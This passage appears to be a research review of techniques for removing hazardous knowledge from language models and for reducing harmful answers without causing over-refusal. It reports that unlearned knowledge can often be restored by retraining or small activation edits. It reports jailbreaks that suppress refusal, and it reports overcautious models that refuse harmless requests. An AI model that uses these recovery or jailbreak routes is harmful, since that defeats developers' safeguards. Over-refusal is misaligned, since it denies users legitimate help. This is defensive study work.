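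The two accounts also imply different results for the narrow fault when the harmful directions are removed. The insecure-code feature has a cosine of 0.209 with a toxic direction, so ablating that direction would remove only about 4% of the feature, and the model should keep writing insecure code. If a single character produces both the narrow fault and the broad misbehaviour, they should disappear together. In Nadaf's main experiment they did, and the share of the model's answers that followed the narrow bad lesson fell from 90% to zero. But he measured that lesson with the same alignment score as the broad misbehaviour, so anything that raised the score everywhere would have made both disappear. Training on insecure code and checking the output with a security scanner would measure the narrow fault separately.

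## Can hazardous knowledge be removed without losing the benign knowledge beside it?

Fine-tuning can spread a narrow fault across everything a model does, whereas unlearning is meant to remove only chosen knowledge or behaviour from a trained model. To do this, a developer needs two collections of text, a forget set containing what the model should lose and a retain set on which it should stay unchanged.

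Nathaniel Li and co-authors introduced both the WMDP questions, now the field's usual test, and RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). RMU retrains a few layers of the model to make this sum small:

‖h(forget text) − c·u‖² + α‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖²

Here h is the edited model's activation at a chosen layer, h₀ is the original model's, u is a random unit vector, and c and α are constants. The first term pushes activations on hazardous text towards a meaningless vector, and the second term keeps activations on benign text close to their original values.

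In Khoriaty and colleagues' comparison, RMU reduced a small Gemma model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions to near chance and left its general score intact. But *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (2024) attributes most of RMU's effect to a large amount of "junk" that it adds to the residual stream on hazardous text, which makes the model incoherent. Removing the junk mostly restored the model's coherence and recovered much, but not all, of its hazardous knowledge.

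### Damaged neighbours and returning knowledge

Unlearning methods make a model less likely to produce a given sentence, which can happen in many ways. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, use the example "The capital of France is Paris". A model could lose this fact, but it could also lose the meaning of "capital" or the rule that an answer follows "is". The weight changes that unlearn this sentence had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with those that unlearn "The capital of Spain is Madrid", so unlearning one fact would do a lot of damage to the other.

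The way training changes weights explains the spillover. A weight matrix W in an MLP turns an incoming activation a into the output Wa. Training on one token changes W by a multiple of g ⊗ a, the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is gᵢaⱼ, where g is the gradient at the output. For a different prompt with activation a′, the output then changes by a multiple of

(g ⊗ a)a′ = g(a·a′)

The edit affects every prompt in proportion to how much its activation overlaps with a. The cosine between two such weight changes is cos(a, a′) × cos(g, g′), so it can reach 0.84 only if the activations and the gradients each have a cosine of at least 0.84. Prompts about France and Spain share most of their activation, as medical and non-medical prompts did in the earlier example of bad advice spreading between subjects.

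Unlearning can also fail because the knowledge comes back. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have lost, then tested them on others. Accuracy returned to 88% of its original level. The tested facts could not be inferred from the retraining facts, so the models must still have stored them. Researchers now use brief retraining like this to check whether unlearning has removed the knowledge.

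Sondej and Yang found that hazardous knowledge is more likely to return when removing it also damages benign knowledge. They ran unlearning 50 times and noted when each model's loss on benign text had risen by 0.1%. What a model unlearned before that point stayed unlearned after retraining, but most of what it unlearned later came back. Deeb and Roger had allowed a rise of 5%, which may be why they found so little lasting removal. Sondej and Yang propose that a damaging edit mostly breaks general concepts that the hazardous facts depend on, and that retraining on any text from the same field repairs those concepts and makes the facts accessible again.

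### What the strong directions contain

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, looked for these general concepts in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the model on paraphrased facts from WMDP's biology questions and computed the principal components of the activations entering an MLP. Principal components are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. They then measured how much the model's activations on ordinary biology web pages varied along the same directions.

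At the layer shown, the 50 strongest directions for hazardous text also accounted for 36.4% of the variation in benign text, a large share for 50 directions in a 4,096-dimensional space. In a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, the figure was 30.5%.

To see what the directions represent, the researchers passed them through the matrix that turns a model's final activations into token predictions. The strong directions mapped to broad words such as "virus", "RNA" and "outbreaks", and very common ones such as "the" and "in". The weak directions responded to particular laboratory techniques and virus strains. So the strong directions have both benign and harmful uses, because a model needs the concept of a virus for both vaccines and weapons. The information specific to the hazardous facts is spread over many weak directions.

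Among the directions that Sondej and colleagues analysed, four older unlearning methods put 33% to 41% of their weight changes into the strongest 50, and retraining on hazardous text put 34% of its changes there. This would explain why the older methods harm benign biology knowledge, which needs the concepts they damage, and why retraining reverses the unlearning, since it changes the same directions.

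Along the strong directions, activations varied about four times as much on hazardous text as on benign text, compared with 1.3 to 1.4 times as much along the weak ones. Part of that contrast comes from the method, which picks directions that vary a lot on hazardous text. Still, the reason for leaving the strong directions alone has to be how much benign text depends on them in total, not that they are less typical of hazardous text.

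A small example shows why that is enough. Suppose a model has one strong direction and 50 weak ones. A unit of editing suppresses the hazardous facts by 10 along the strong direction and by 1 along a weak one. Benign text has a variance of 100 along the strong direction and 1 along each weak one, and the damage to it is the variance times the square of the edit, summed over all directions. An ordinary training step edits each direction in proportion to its effect on the hazardous facts. If the researcher stops at a total damage of 51, that step suppresses the facts by about 10.7, and the strong direction accounts for more than 99% of the damage. If the researcher instead divides each direction's effect by its benign variance, the strong direction gets an edit of 0.1 and each weak one gets 1. For the same total damage, this suppresses the facts by 51, almost five times as much.

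### Editing the weak directions

RepSelect applies this idea by damping the strong directions before each weight change:

a′ = a − Σᵢ (1 − λ_min/λᵢ)(a·vᵢ)vᵢ

The sum runs over the 512 strongest directions vᵢ. Each λᵢ is the strength of a direction, and λ_min is the smallest of the 512. The component along a direction ten times as strong as the weakest shrinks to a tenth of its size, and components outside the 512 directions don't change. RepSelect damps the gradients in the same way and computes the weight change from the two damped vectors. It uses the formula only to determine where the edit goes, so the model's activations on ordinary prompts are not damped.

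An earlier version of this method, CIR, removed 24 activation directions and 36 gradient directions completely instead of damping them. Sondej and Yang report that it caused a lasting drop in Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on hazardous facts, more than 30 times larger than the best rival method they tested, with a thirtieth of the disruption.

Sondej and colleagues tested RepSelect on three models and five datasets. Three datasets contained knowledge (hazardous biology, hazardous cybersecurity and facts about real people), and two contained harmful tendencies (abusive answers about animals and sycophancy). They stopped each method once the model's predictions on Wikipedia text had changed by a fixed small amount. They then retrained each model on related facts or answers and measured the probability it gave to those the method was meant to remove. In all 15 combinations of model and dataset, the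 drop in probability that remained after retraining was 4 to 40 times larger with RepSelect than with the best of five older methods, with a median of 10 times. MMLU accuracy stayed within 1% to 2% of the original.

Such ratios depend heavily on the older methods, some of which barely changed the models before reaching the disruption limit, so the absolute figures are more informative. For hazardous biology in Llama, the probability of the correct answer was 1.7% after RepSelect and 3.3% after retraining. In another test, with five related questions and answers in the prompt, the unedited model scored 51.7%, a model edited with RMU 29.4%, and the RepSelect model 0.1%.

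Removing a tendency was harder. For abusive answers about animals, the lasting drop in probability was about 13% per token. Sondej and colleagues point out that this compounds, leaving a 50-token answer with about 0.1% of its original probability (0.87⁵⁰). But this figure covers only one exact wording, and a model can phrase an abusive answer in many other ways.

Further experiments support the explanation as well as the method. Without the damping, the same procedure could not unlearn anything within the disruption limit. Retraining that concentrated on the weak directions, where RepSelect makes its edits, recovered less of the removed knowledge than ordinary retraining. The researchers also found that the method works better when it takes the strong directions from the benign text and divides by the square of their strength. Squared strength is approximately the benign variance, so this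 is the rule from the worked example.

The results are less clear about the benign knowledge closest to the hazard, because MMLU covers many subjects and Wikipedia text covers even more. Virology is only one of MMLU's 57 subjects, and a 20-point drop in accuracy in three subjects of average size would lower the overall score by about one point, which is within the reported range. The experiment also targeted a small set of facts. The biology forget set held three paraphrases each of 189 questions, and the question counts imply that the test questions were among them. RepSelect therefore removed a list of facts, and a developer who wants to remove a field of hazardous knowledge would need a list that covers it.

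### Protecting the benign directions exactly

Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, starts from a similar diagnosis but forbids any edit along the main benign directions. Ronchetti used 2,595 pairs of requests, each matching a hazardous request with a benign one from the same field. For each layer to be edited, the method finds a set of perpendicular directions V that together hold 95% of the squared length of the activations on the benign requests. It then restricts the weight change ΔW to

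ΔW(I − VVᵀ)

The bracket removes the part of an activation that lies along the benign directions. If an activation lies entirely along them, nothing is left and the layer's output does not change. In the earlier example, knowledge of virology is at (1, 0) and the harmful direction is at (0.6, 0.8). Protecting (1, 0) reduces the harmful direction to (0, 0.8), so the edit responds only to the malicious aim.

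This works only if the benign directions leave enough room. In the layers that Ronchetti edited, they took up an average of 8% of the dimensions, so space was not the problem. The table shows the version of the method that trains the weight change, with values before and after the edit:

| Model | Hazardous requests answered | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5% → 3.9% | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% |
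| Gemma 3 4B | 30.6% → 23.3% | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8% → 99.6% | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% |
| Granite 4.2 3B | 78.0% → 66.9% | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% |

After the edit, Qwen answered far fewer hazardous requests and still answered all 519 benign requests in the test, but its score on hazardous cybersecurity questions hardly changed. Ronchetti concludes that the edit mainly makes the model more likely to refuse and leaves the facts in place. Results from SmolLM3 support this conclusion, because that model almost never refused before the edit and did not start refusing after it. The conclusion also fits Epifantsev and colleagues' evidence that Llama represents refusal separately from hazardous knowledge.

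Granite is the only model in the table that lost much hazardous knowledge, and its MMLU score fell by 20 points. Ronchetti reports that, across all the versions tested, general accuracy fell substantially wherever the hazardous score did. The guarantee covers only the directions that the benign requests used, and general exam questions presumably use others.

The benign score is also a weak test of what the projection protects. It measures whether the model answers a request instead of refusing it, but not whether the answer is right. Ronchetti reports no loss on this score even for an edit without the projection. The retraining test is weak too. Qwen's hazardous score did not recover over 100 training steps, but it had fallen by only about one point before retraining, and the standard error on 1,987 questions is about 1.1 points.

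The choice of layers may matter more than the projection. Ronchetti edited the outputs of attention blocks in the last quarter of each model, partly because editing MLPs would have required much more memory. Sondej and colleagues edited MLPs, which earlier research suggests hold most of a model's facts. Applying Ronchetti's projection to MLPs would show whether it can remove facts while exactly protecting benign directions.

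### Hidden or removed?

A model whose score drops to the level of guessing may have lost the answers or only the ability to give them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models to which other researchers had applied unlearning methods using WMDP's cybersecurity text. They conclude that most of the methods appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

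Shone and Dunlap compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the four answers, rather than asking it to choose a letter. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), reports that in 14 of 23 unlearned models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions that the model had answered correctly before unlearning. It also reports that some unlearned models scored close to 25% when they had to choose a letter, which would normally count as successful unlearning.

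Shone and Dunlap found that the methods hid the models' answers in two main ways. Some in effect trained the model to treat cybersecurity text as a trigger that scrambled its later computation. This resembles the "junk" in RMU, and the methods that looked best on the letter test worked this way. Other methods left the computation mostly intact until the last layers, which suppressed the answer. These methods raised the activity of neurons that fire on all text, usually by a factor of 3 to 50.

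The researchers also checked whether reversing these changes brought the answers back. For two methods, unlearning had shifted the activations on cybersecurity questions in a common direction. When they removed that direction, the correct answer ranked first on 72–84% of questions, up from 32–47%. In several other models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers rank first again. Changes this small could not have restored facts that were no longer in the weights.

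A model with a real gap in its knowledge answers differently. When Shone and Dunlap disabled the neurons that Llama relied on to recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges, another Latin American writer. It had lost the link to García Márquez and gave an answer that fitted the information it still had.

*AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), from Microsoft Research, also found that standard tests can be misleading. Models that seemed to have forgotten something no longer seemed to have done so when the researchers changed the questions or prompted them strategically.

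The ranking test would be a useful check on RepSelect too. Sondej and colleagues mainly measured the probability of the correct answer, which can fall a long way and still be higher than the probability of any of the three wrong answers. In the CIR experiments, an edit that directly lowered the correct token's score stopped the model from recalling hazardous answers, but the model could still recognise them in multiple-choice questions. Edits that targeted activations inside the model removed both abilities. RepSelect trains on the output, so it might leave recognition intact even though neither prompting nor retraining restored recall.

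Clamping a sparse autoencoder's latents also only hides knowledge, so *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to make such edits permanent.

### Leaving the knowledge out of training

A developer can instead filter the hazardous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. But hazardous and benign knowledge can be entangled in the text too. A chemistry textbook may teach a dangerous reaction on the same page as a useful one, and the developer must keep or drop the whole page. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) gives a small-scale example, in which models trained on Wikipedia were meant to learn no biology. A weak filter dropped only the articles classed as biology, which left in any biology contained in articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. A strict filter dropped those articles too, removing that biology along with the material on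 the other subjects.

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that trains a model on all the text but controls which parts of the network learn from it. During training, a mask blocks some of the gradients depending on the text, so that chosen material changes only chosen parts of the network. If all the biology text updates one block of weights and other text updates the rest, a developer can later delete the biology block.

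The method does not need perfect labels. If the developer misses some biology articles, the reserved block probably still handles much of the unlabelled text because it already predicts biology well, which leaves the rest of the network less to learn from it. A data filter would have let those articles through. *Beyond Data Filtering* used a refined form of gradient routing and achieved a better trade-off between removing biology knowledge and keeping other knowledge than either filter did. Restoring the lost biology took seven times as much retraining as after conventional unlearning.

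The newest version also lets developers restore the removed knowledge. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which stores each category of dangerous knowledge in its own module that the developer can switch on or off for different users. With four modules, one training run produces 16 possible versions of the model. Training a separate filtered model for each version would be far too expensive at the scale of the largest models. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching off a module gave roughly the same result as training without that category of data.

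Switching a module on only for approved users suits cases where a harmful and a benign use look the same inside the model, because a company can verify a vaccine researcher's identity and switch on the virology module for them. Everyone else loses the module's benign uses along with the harmful ones, including legitimate users who have not been verified.

The evidence for GRAM is still limited. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, notes that the tests measured how well the models predicted text, not how well they performed real tasks, and that nobody has tried the method on the largest models or applied it to Claude. It also warns that some abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that neither filtering nor GRAM can separate them cleanly.

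### Can general skill rebuild what is missing?

A capable model may not need much of the material that a filter removes, at least for hacking. Breaking into software requires reading code, finding mistakes in it and testing ideas, all of which a model learns from ordinary programming. The model can also check its own work, because an attempted attack either succeeds or fails. A filter that removed everything useful for hacking would also have to remove a good deal of ordinary programming material.

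Isolated, arbitrary facts are harder to rebuild than skills that follow from general principles, so their removal should last longer. A model that has lost the name of a novel's author can infer that the author was probably Latin American, but it cannot determine from its remaining knowledge whether the answer is García Márquez or Borges. Measured properties of a particular virus strain should be similarly hard to rebuild, because a model could not derive them without doing the experiment. Biology probably has more such facts than hacking does, though none of these studies compares the two directly.

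A model that can search the web or read a document in its prompt may not need to have stored even arbitrary details. A reader of the GRAM announcement on LessWrong asked whether GRAM will remain useful once models can learn continually and re-derive any missing knowledge. There is already evidence that filtered models can regain the missing abilities. AE Studio's *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* compares GRAM with a filtered model that later received a small amount of extra training to restore its dual-use abilities, and describes this as a competitive alternative. This is convenient for a developer who wants to serve trusted users, but it also means that leaving material out of the original training offers limited protection once other people can train the model further.

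The methods that best protect benign knowledge may also leave a model best able to recover hazardous knowledge. RepSelect spares the directions for "virus" and "RNA" because vaccine research needs them, but a model needs the same concepts to understand a hazardous paper or work out a missing step. Retraining tests check whether old facts return, but not whether the model can work out or look up new ones. A more demanding test would give an unlearned model reference material and time to reason, then compare its performance on hazardous tasks with the original model's.

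## Can harmful behaviour be suppressed without making the model less useful?

Developers more often want to change a model's behaviour than its knowledge, which is what unlearning targets. They usually do this by making the model refuse more harmful requests, and the most visible side effect is over-refusal, where the model also refuses harmless ones. For example, a cautious chat model may refuse to tell a cook how to cut the heads off some fish because the request sounds violent.

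The model may have classified the request as harmful, or it may have refused despite classifying it as harmless, as Zhao and colleagues found models can do. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) reports that over-refused prompts lie in the boundary region between malicious and benign ones. Training a model to refuse the malicious prompts nearest that boundary is therefore likely to affect harmless requests like the cook's as well.

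### Cleaning the direction

In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tried to remove unwanted refusals while keeping the wanted ones. They computed two directions, each as a difference in mean activations. The true refusal direction, v, is the usual refusal direction. The false refusal direction, w, is the difference between harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, and ordinary harmless prompts.

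Ablating w made Llama 2 7B answer every alarming but harmless prompt in the test, up from 15%. But the share of harmful prompts it answered also rose, from 2% to 46%. Wang and colleagues therefore subtracted the part of w that overlaps with v before ablating it:

w′ = w − λ(v·w)v

Here v has length 1. At λ = 1, w′ is at right angles to v, and at λ = 0 it is the original w. They repeated the experiment with λ = 1 on five models:

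| Model | Alarming but harmless prompts answered | Harmful prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 60.9% → 74.2% | 3.2% → 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.3% → 47.6% | 3.1% → 6.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.8% → 65.6% | 1.6% → 5.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.5% → 26.7% | 1.6% → 2.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.7% → 30.5% | 2.3% → 0.8% |

MMLU accuracy fell by at most 0.8 points. The harmful set has only 128 prompts, so even the largest rise means about five more prompts answered. However, the harmless prompts came from the same dataset as those used to compute w, and the gains were often smaller on other datasets. On a hard subset of XSTest, for example, Gemma improved by only 1.5 points.

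Llama 2 7B's answer to the cook's question changed as λ was lowered. At λ = 1, the model still refused, on the grounds that removing the heads was neither safe nor hygienic. At 0.8, it discussed the question but warned that the procedure could harm the fish's health. At 0.6, it gave instructions.

Lowering λ also weakens refusal of harmful requests, slowly at first. Let v be (1, 0) and w be (0.6, 0.8). Ablating w′ then removes none of the true refusal component at λ = 1, about 2% at 0.8, 8% at 0.6 and 36% at 0. This fits Wang and colleagues' advice to keep λ between 0.8 and 1 for most of the models they studied. Lower values were also workable in Llama 2 13B, presumably because its two directions overlapped less. The angle is only part of the explanation, because Wang and colleagues chose the most effective w′ from all layers, and in Llama 3 8B the chosen w′ came from much later layers than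 the true refusal direction as λ rose.

Cleaning works when the two kinds of refusal have separate parts that a difference in means has mixed together, but not when they depend on the same feature. A request about cutting off a head probably activates a feature for violence whether the victim is a fish or a person. Full cleaning leaves that feature intact, so the model still refuses a cook who asks about the fish. Partial cleaning weakens the feature for harmful requests as well as benign ones.

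The approach also works less well for adding refusal than for removing it, because any remaining overlap matters more when adding. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested a version that removes the false-refusal part of a refusal vector and adds the rest on every prompt. Llama 3.1 8B then resisted 83% of jailbreaks, up from about half, but it answered 62% of harmless XSTest prompts, down from 92%.

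Later work has moved away from a single false-refusal direction. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) finds partial support for the view that no single direction captures over-refusal across tasks. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) computes a refusal subspace from the gradients of harmful prompts and, during training, removes the part of an over-refused prompt's gradient that lies in that subspace. The proof that this reduces over-refusal depends on a condition that may not hold for every prompt.

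### Steering only when needed

A second strategy leaves the refusal direction as it is but, like Ding and colleagues' gate, applies the edit only to prompts that seem harmful. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) introduced this as CAST. A condition vector c represents a kind of prompt, and the rule is roughly

x′ = x + αr if cos(x, c) > θ, otherwise x′ = x

where r is the refusal vector and θ is a threshold. According to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), CAST makes this check only while the model reads the prompt, using one of the earlier layers. Developers can combine several conditions, or reverse the comparison so that the model refuses everything outside one subject.

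Conditional steering can work even if r would disrupt every benign task, because it never applies r to benign prompts. But it requires the activations of harmful and benign prompts to differ in a way the check can detect.

AlphaSteer, the method of Sheng and colleagues, replaces the threshold with a matrix:

x′ = x + αΔPx

P is a projection like Ronchetti's, which removes the benign part of an activation, and Δ turns what is left into the refusal vector, r. Suppose benign activations all lie along (1, 0) and a malicious prompt has the activation (2, 1). P keeps only the second entry, and Δ multiplies r by it. Nothing is added to a benign activation of (5, 0), while all of r is added to the malicious prompt's activation. If the cook's question is at (2, 0.3), 30% of r is added, which may or may not be enough to make the model refuse.

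Real benign activations vary at least slightly in almost every direction, so an exact projection would leave nothing. Sheng and colleagues treat the directions with the least variation as unused, which makes the protection approximate. In their tests, AlphaSteer raised the share of jailbreaks that Gemma 2 9B resisted from 25% to 98%. The model still answered 79% of harmless XSTest prompts, down from 82%, and its GSM8K score stayed at 79%. Adding the refusal vector to every prompt stopped slightly more jailbreaks but cut the XSTest score to 6% and the GSM8K score to zero.

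In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) made a harder independent test. For each model, they collected 50 harmful requests that it had answered. They had a language model write 19 variants of each request, such as paraphrases and translations, and 10 harmless requests that resembled it. Five of these copied its structure and five reused its alarming words. AdaSteer, another method in the comparison, varies the steering strength according to a harmfulness signal.

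| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful refused | Harmless answered | MMLU | Gemma 3 4B: harmful refused | Harmless answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.2% | 97.1% | 68.3% | 18.2% | 98.8% | 58.4% |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | 65.8% | 65.8% | 94.8% | 48.2% |
| AdaSteer | 88.5% | 65.3% | 62.5% | 87.6% | 86.7% | 54.4% |
| CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | 68.2% | 58.5% | 76.8% | 57.9% |
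| Steering every prompt | 88.4% | 47.8% | 62.1% | 87.1% | 28.4% | 41.2% |

All three selective methods make models refuse far fewer harmless requests than steering every prompt does, and Llama still refuses nearly as many harmful ones. Each method still has drawbacks; CAST, for example, barely changed Llama's MMLU score but made it refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

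AlphaSteer had the opposite problem on Gemma, where it spared the neighbours but lowered MMLU by 10 points. As with Ronchetti's edit, exam questions may use directions that the benign sample did not cover. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) supports this, since a similar method preserved benign performance better when it had more benign examples. On Llama, most of AlphaSteer's mistakes were on neighbours that copied a harmful request's structure, so it apparently responded more to structure than to alarming words.

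### When the check is wrong

Sheng and colleagues also ran CAST, and all three of their models scored zero on both sets of mathematics problems. They believe CAST's check misclassified the problems as malicious prompts. Llama still answered 90% of the harmless but alarming-sounding prompts in XSTest, so that test alone would not have revealed the failure.

Other teams got very different results from CAST on the same Llama model. *HARC* reports that the GSM8K score fell from 74% to 58%, while Canesse and colleagues found almost no change on MMLU. Much of the variation probably comes from how each team set the check. *C-ΔΘ* describes choosing the layer and threshold that best separate harmful from harmless training prompts. If those prompts include no mathematics, this procedure can select a setting that also blocks mathematics.

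When harmful requests are rare, even a good check can refuse more harmless requests than harmful ones. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a check that catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly refuses 1% of harmless ones will refuse 99 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones out of every 100,000 requests.

Some methods vary the strength of steering instead of turning it fully on or off. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) adjusts the strength at every token, and reports a better trade-off between suppressing harmful behaviour and keeping the model useful than AlphaSteer on three models. A developer can also see which tokens triggered the steering.

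Adding a fixed vector can be somewhat selective even without a check on each prompt. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) extracted a direction from a reasoning model that had learned to resist jailbreaks, and added it to the original Qwen3-8B. The model began to refuse jailbreaks. False refusals stayed near zero at moderate strengths and reached about 21% only at the highest. Because the vector was the same for every prompt, the selectivity must come from how the model responds to it. Jailbreak prompts may be closer to the point where later layers trigger a refusal, so a smaller change is enough.

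### Tying refusal to harmfulness

A third strategy is to retrain the model, but ordinary safety training can make it refuse far too many harmless prompts. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned two small Llama models on the prompts that most often led the models to give harmful answers. The success rate of jailbreaks fell from 11.5% for one model and 20.1% for the other to between 1% and 3%. But with the basic version of the method, the models' refusal rate on harmless prompts written like jailbreaks rose from 14–22% to 74–94%.

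*HARC* tries to tie refusal more closely to the model's internal signal of harmfulness. It first examines how jailbreaks affect the harmfulness and refusal directions. A jailbreak that asks the model to play a character left the harmfulness signal high but suppressed refusal, while one that rewords the request did the reverse. In both cases, the harmfulness signal was strong once the model had started its harmful answer, but by then it was too late for it to refuse.

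The training method therefore links the two directions, both in the prompt and in the first 32 tokens of the answer. Let p_harm and p_ref be the cosines between the activation and each direction, and let m be a target value. Training minimises

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref) on harmful prompts

max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref) on harmless prompts

If m is 0.5 and a jailbreak produces a p_harm of 0.6 and a p_ref of 0.1, the entire loss of 0.4 comes from the refusal term, so training strengthens refusal on that prompt. Two other terms train the model to write refusals and penalise changes to its predictions on harmless prompts.

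The results for Llama 3.1 8B include ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, and RepBend, a method that bends the model's activations along learned safety directions:

| Training | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Average ability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 10.9% | 66.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% | 64.7% |
| RepBend | 7.8% | 87.8% | 55.1% |
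| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 67.0% |

HARC was the only one of the three to reduce both jailbreaks and over-refusal. Its developers say this is because it targets only two directions and leaves the rest of the residual stream largely unchanged. That may be part of the reason, but they also gave the largest weight to the penalty for changing harmless predictions, so we can't tell from the table how much the choice of directions contributed.

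HARC achieved this by increasing the overlap between the harmfulness and refusal directions, whose cosine similarity rose in the layers it trained. Overlap is useful when both directions should be active on the same prompts. HARC can help when the model considers a request harmless but refuses it anyway. But if the model judges the cook's question to be harmful, tying refusal more closely to that judgement should make the model more likely to refuse it.

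HARC also depends on the model detecting harm. CodeAttack, a jailbreak that hides a request inside code, activated neither direction on the prompt, and its success rate fell only from 35% to 29%. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, CodeAttack's success rate fell from 69% to 24%, while the other three jailbreaks succeeded less than 1% of the time.

A model can also satisfy a training signal of this kind without changing its behaviour. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* takes models that did not refuse and trains them against a fixed classifier that detects harmful content in their activations. The activations moved to the other side of the classifier's boundary, but the models still represented harmfulness linearly and their answers stayed largely harmful. HARC recomputes its directions every 200 training steps, which makes it harder for a model to satisfy the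 signal this way.

### Adding a trait during training to prevent it

Developers may also want to stop a model from picking up a bad trait from otherwise useful data. Minegishi and colleagues' filter addressed this by removing examples close to toxic latents, while persona vectors let a developer keep all the data. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and co-authors introduced persona vectors in 2025 in work with Anthropic. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a persona vector as a difference-in-means direction for a trait, which an automated process can produce from a description of the trait.

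Subtracting the vector while the model runs suppresses the trait. Preventative steering instead adds the vector during fine-tuning. Suppose the training examples are so sycophantic that fitting them requires a reading of 10 along the sycophancy direction. Without steering, the weights must learn to produce all 10. If the developer adds 10 during training, the examples already fit, so training doesn't push the weights in that direction. Removing the vector afterwards also removes the sycophancy it supplied. If the developer adds only 6, the weights must still learn to produce the other 4.

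*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three models and two traits, sycophancy and hallucination. Steering during fine-tuning only partly prevented the traits. Without steering, fine-tuning raised trait scores from 4–34% to 89–100%. At the highest steering strength, scores were still 28–76% for sycophancy and 70–95% for hallucination. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points across steering strengths.

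Refusal rates changed much more than MMLU scores. Training on hallucinated answers had left the models very likely to answer harmful requests, and the hallucination vector reversed most of this. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of harmful requests answered fell from 91% to 6%. The vector may have had this effect because training a model to invent answers also makes it less likely to decline questions, so the two changes overlap.

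The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects. In the same Qwen model, safety did not change on one benchmark, improved on another, and worsened on a third, where the share of unsafe prompts the model answered rose from 42% to 59%. Each result comes from a single run, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

Steering during training doesn't have to reduce usefulness. In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), the share of exactly correct answers on FoQA, a set of Faroese reading questions, rose from 40.7% without steering to 48.9% at the highest strength. The cause is unclear, but the steering vector may have stopped the model from overfitting.

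A trait that looks absent after training may still be there. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) uses a prompt in place of a vector. During fine-tuning on data that causes emergent misalignment, the system prompt tells the model that it is a malicious assistant. The model can then associate the bad behaviour with the prompt, and it misbehaves much less when the prompt is removed. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 models trained this way on insecure code still became misaligned under some harmless system prompts, including one that told the model to be direct and honest. Using persona vectors might leave a similar hidden trait, and Tang and colleagues' tests weren't designed to find one.

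### Evidence against a separate safety subspace

The methods described so far all assume that something specific to safety can be found inside a model. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues looked for it in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and concluded that no linear subspace is specific to safety.

The researchers subtracted the weights of each base model from those of its aligned version, which developers have trained to be helpful and safe, and found the main directions of this difference. Several defences against harmful fine-tuning treat these directions as a safety subspace. If that is right, later training on harmful data should change the weights along these directions more than training on useful data does.

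To test this, Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers. They kept only the part of each weight change that lay in the subspace, and compared this with keeping only the part that lay along the same number of random directions. The subspace held about the same proportion of the useful changes as of the harmful ones. But changes along its directions affected both mathematics scores and harmfulness more than changes along random directions did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model's behaviour is generally sensitive to the subspace's directions.

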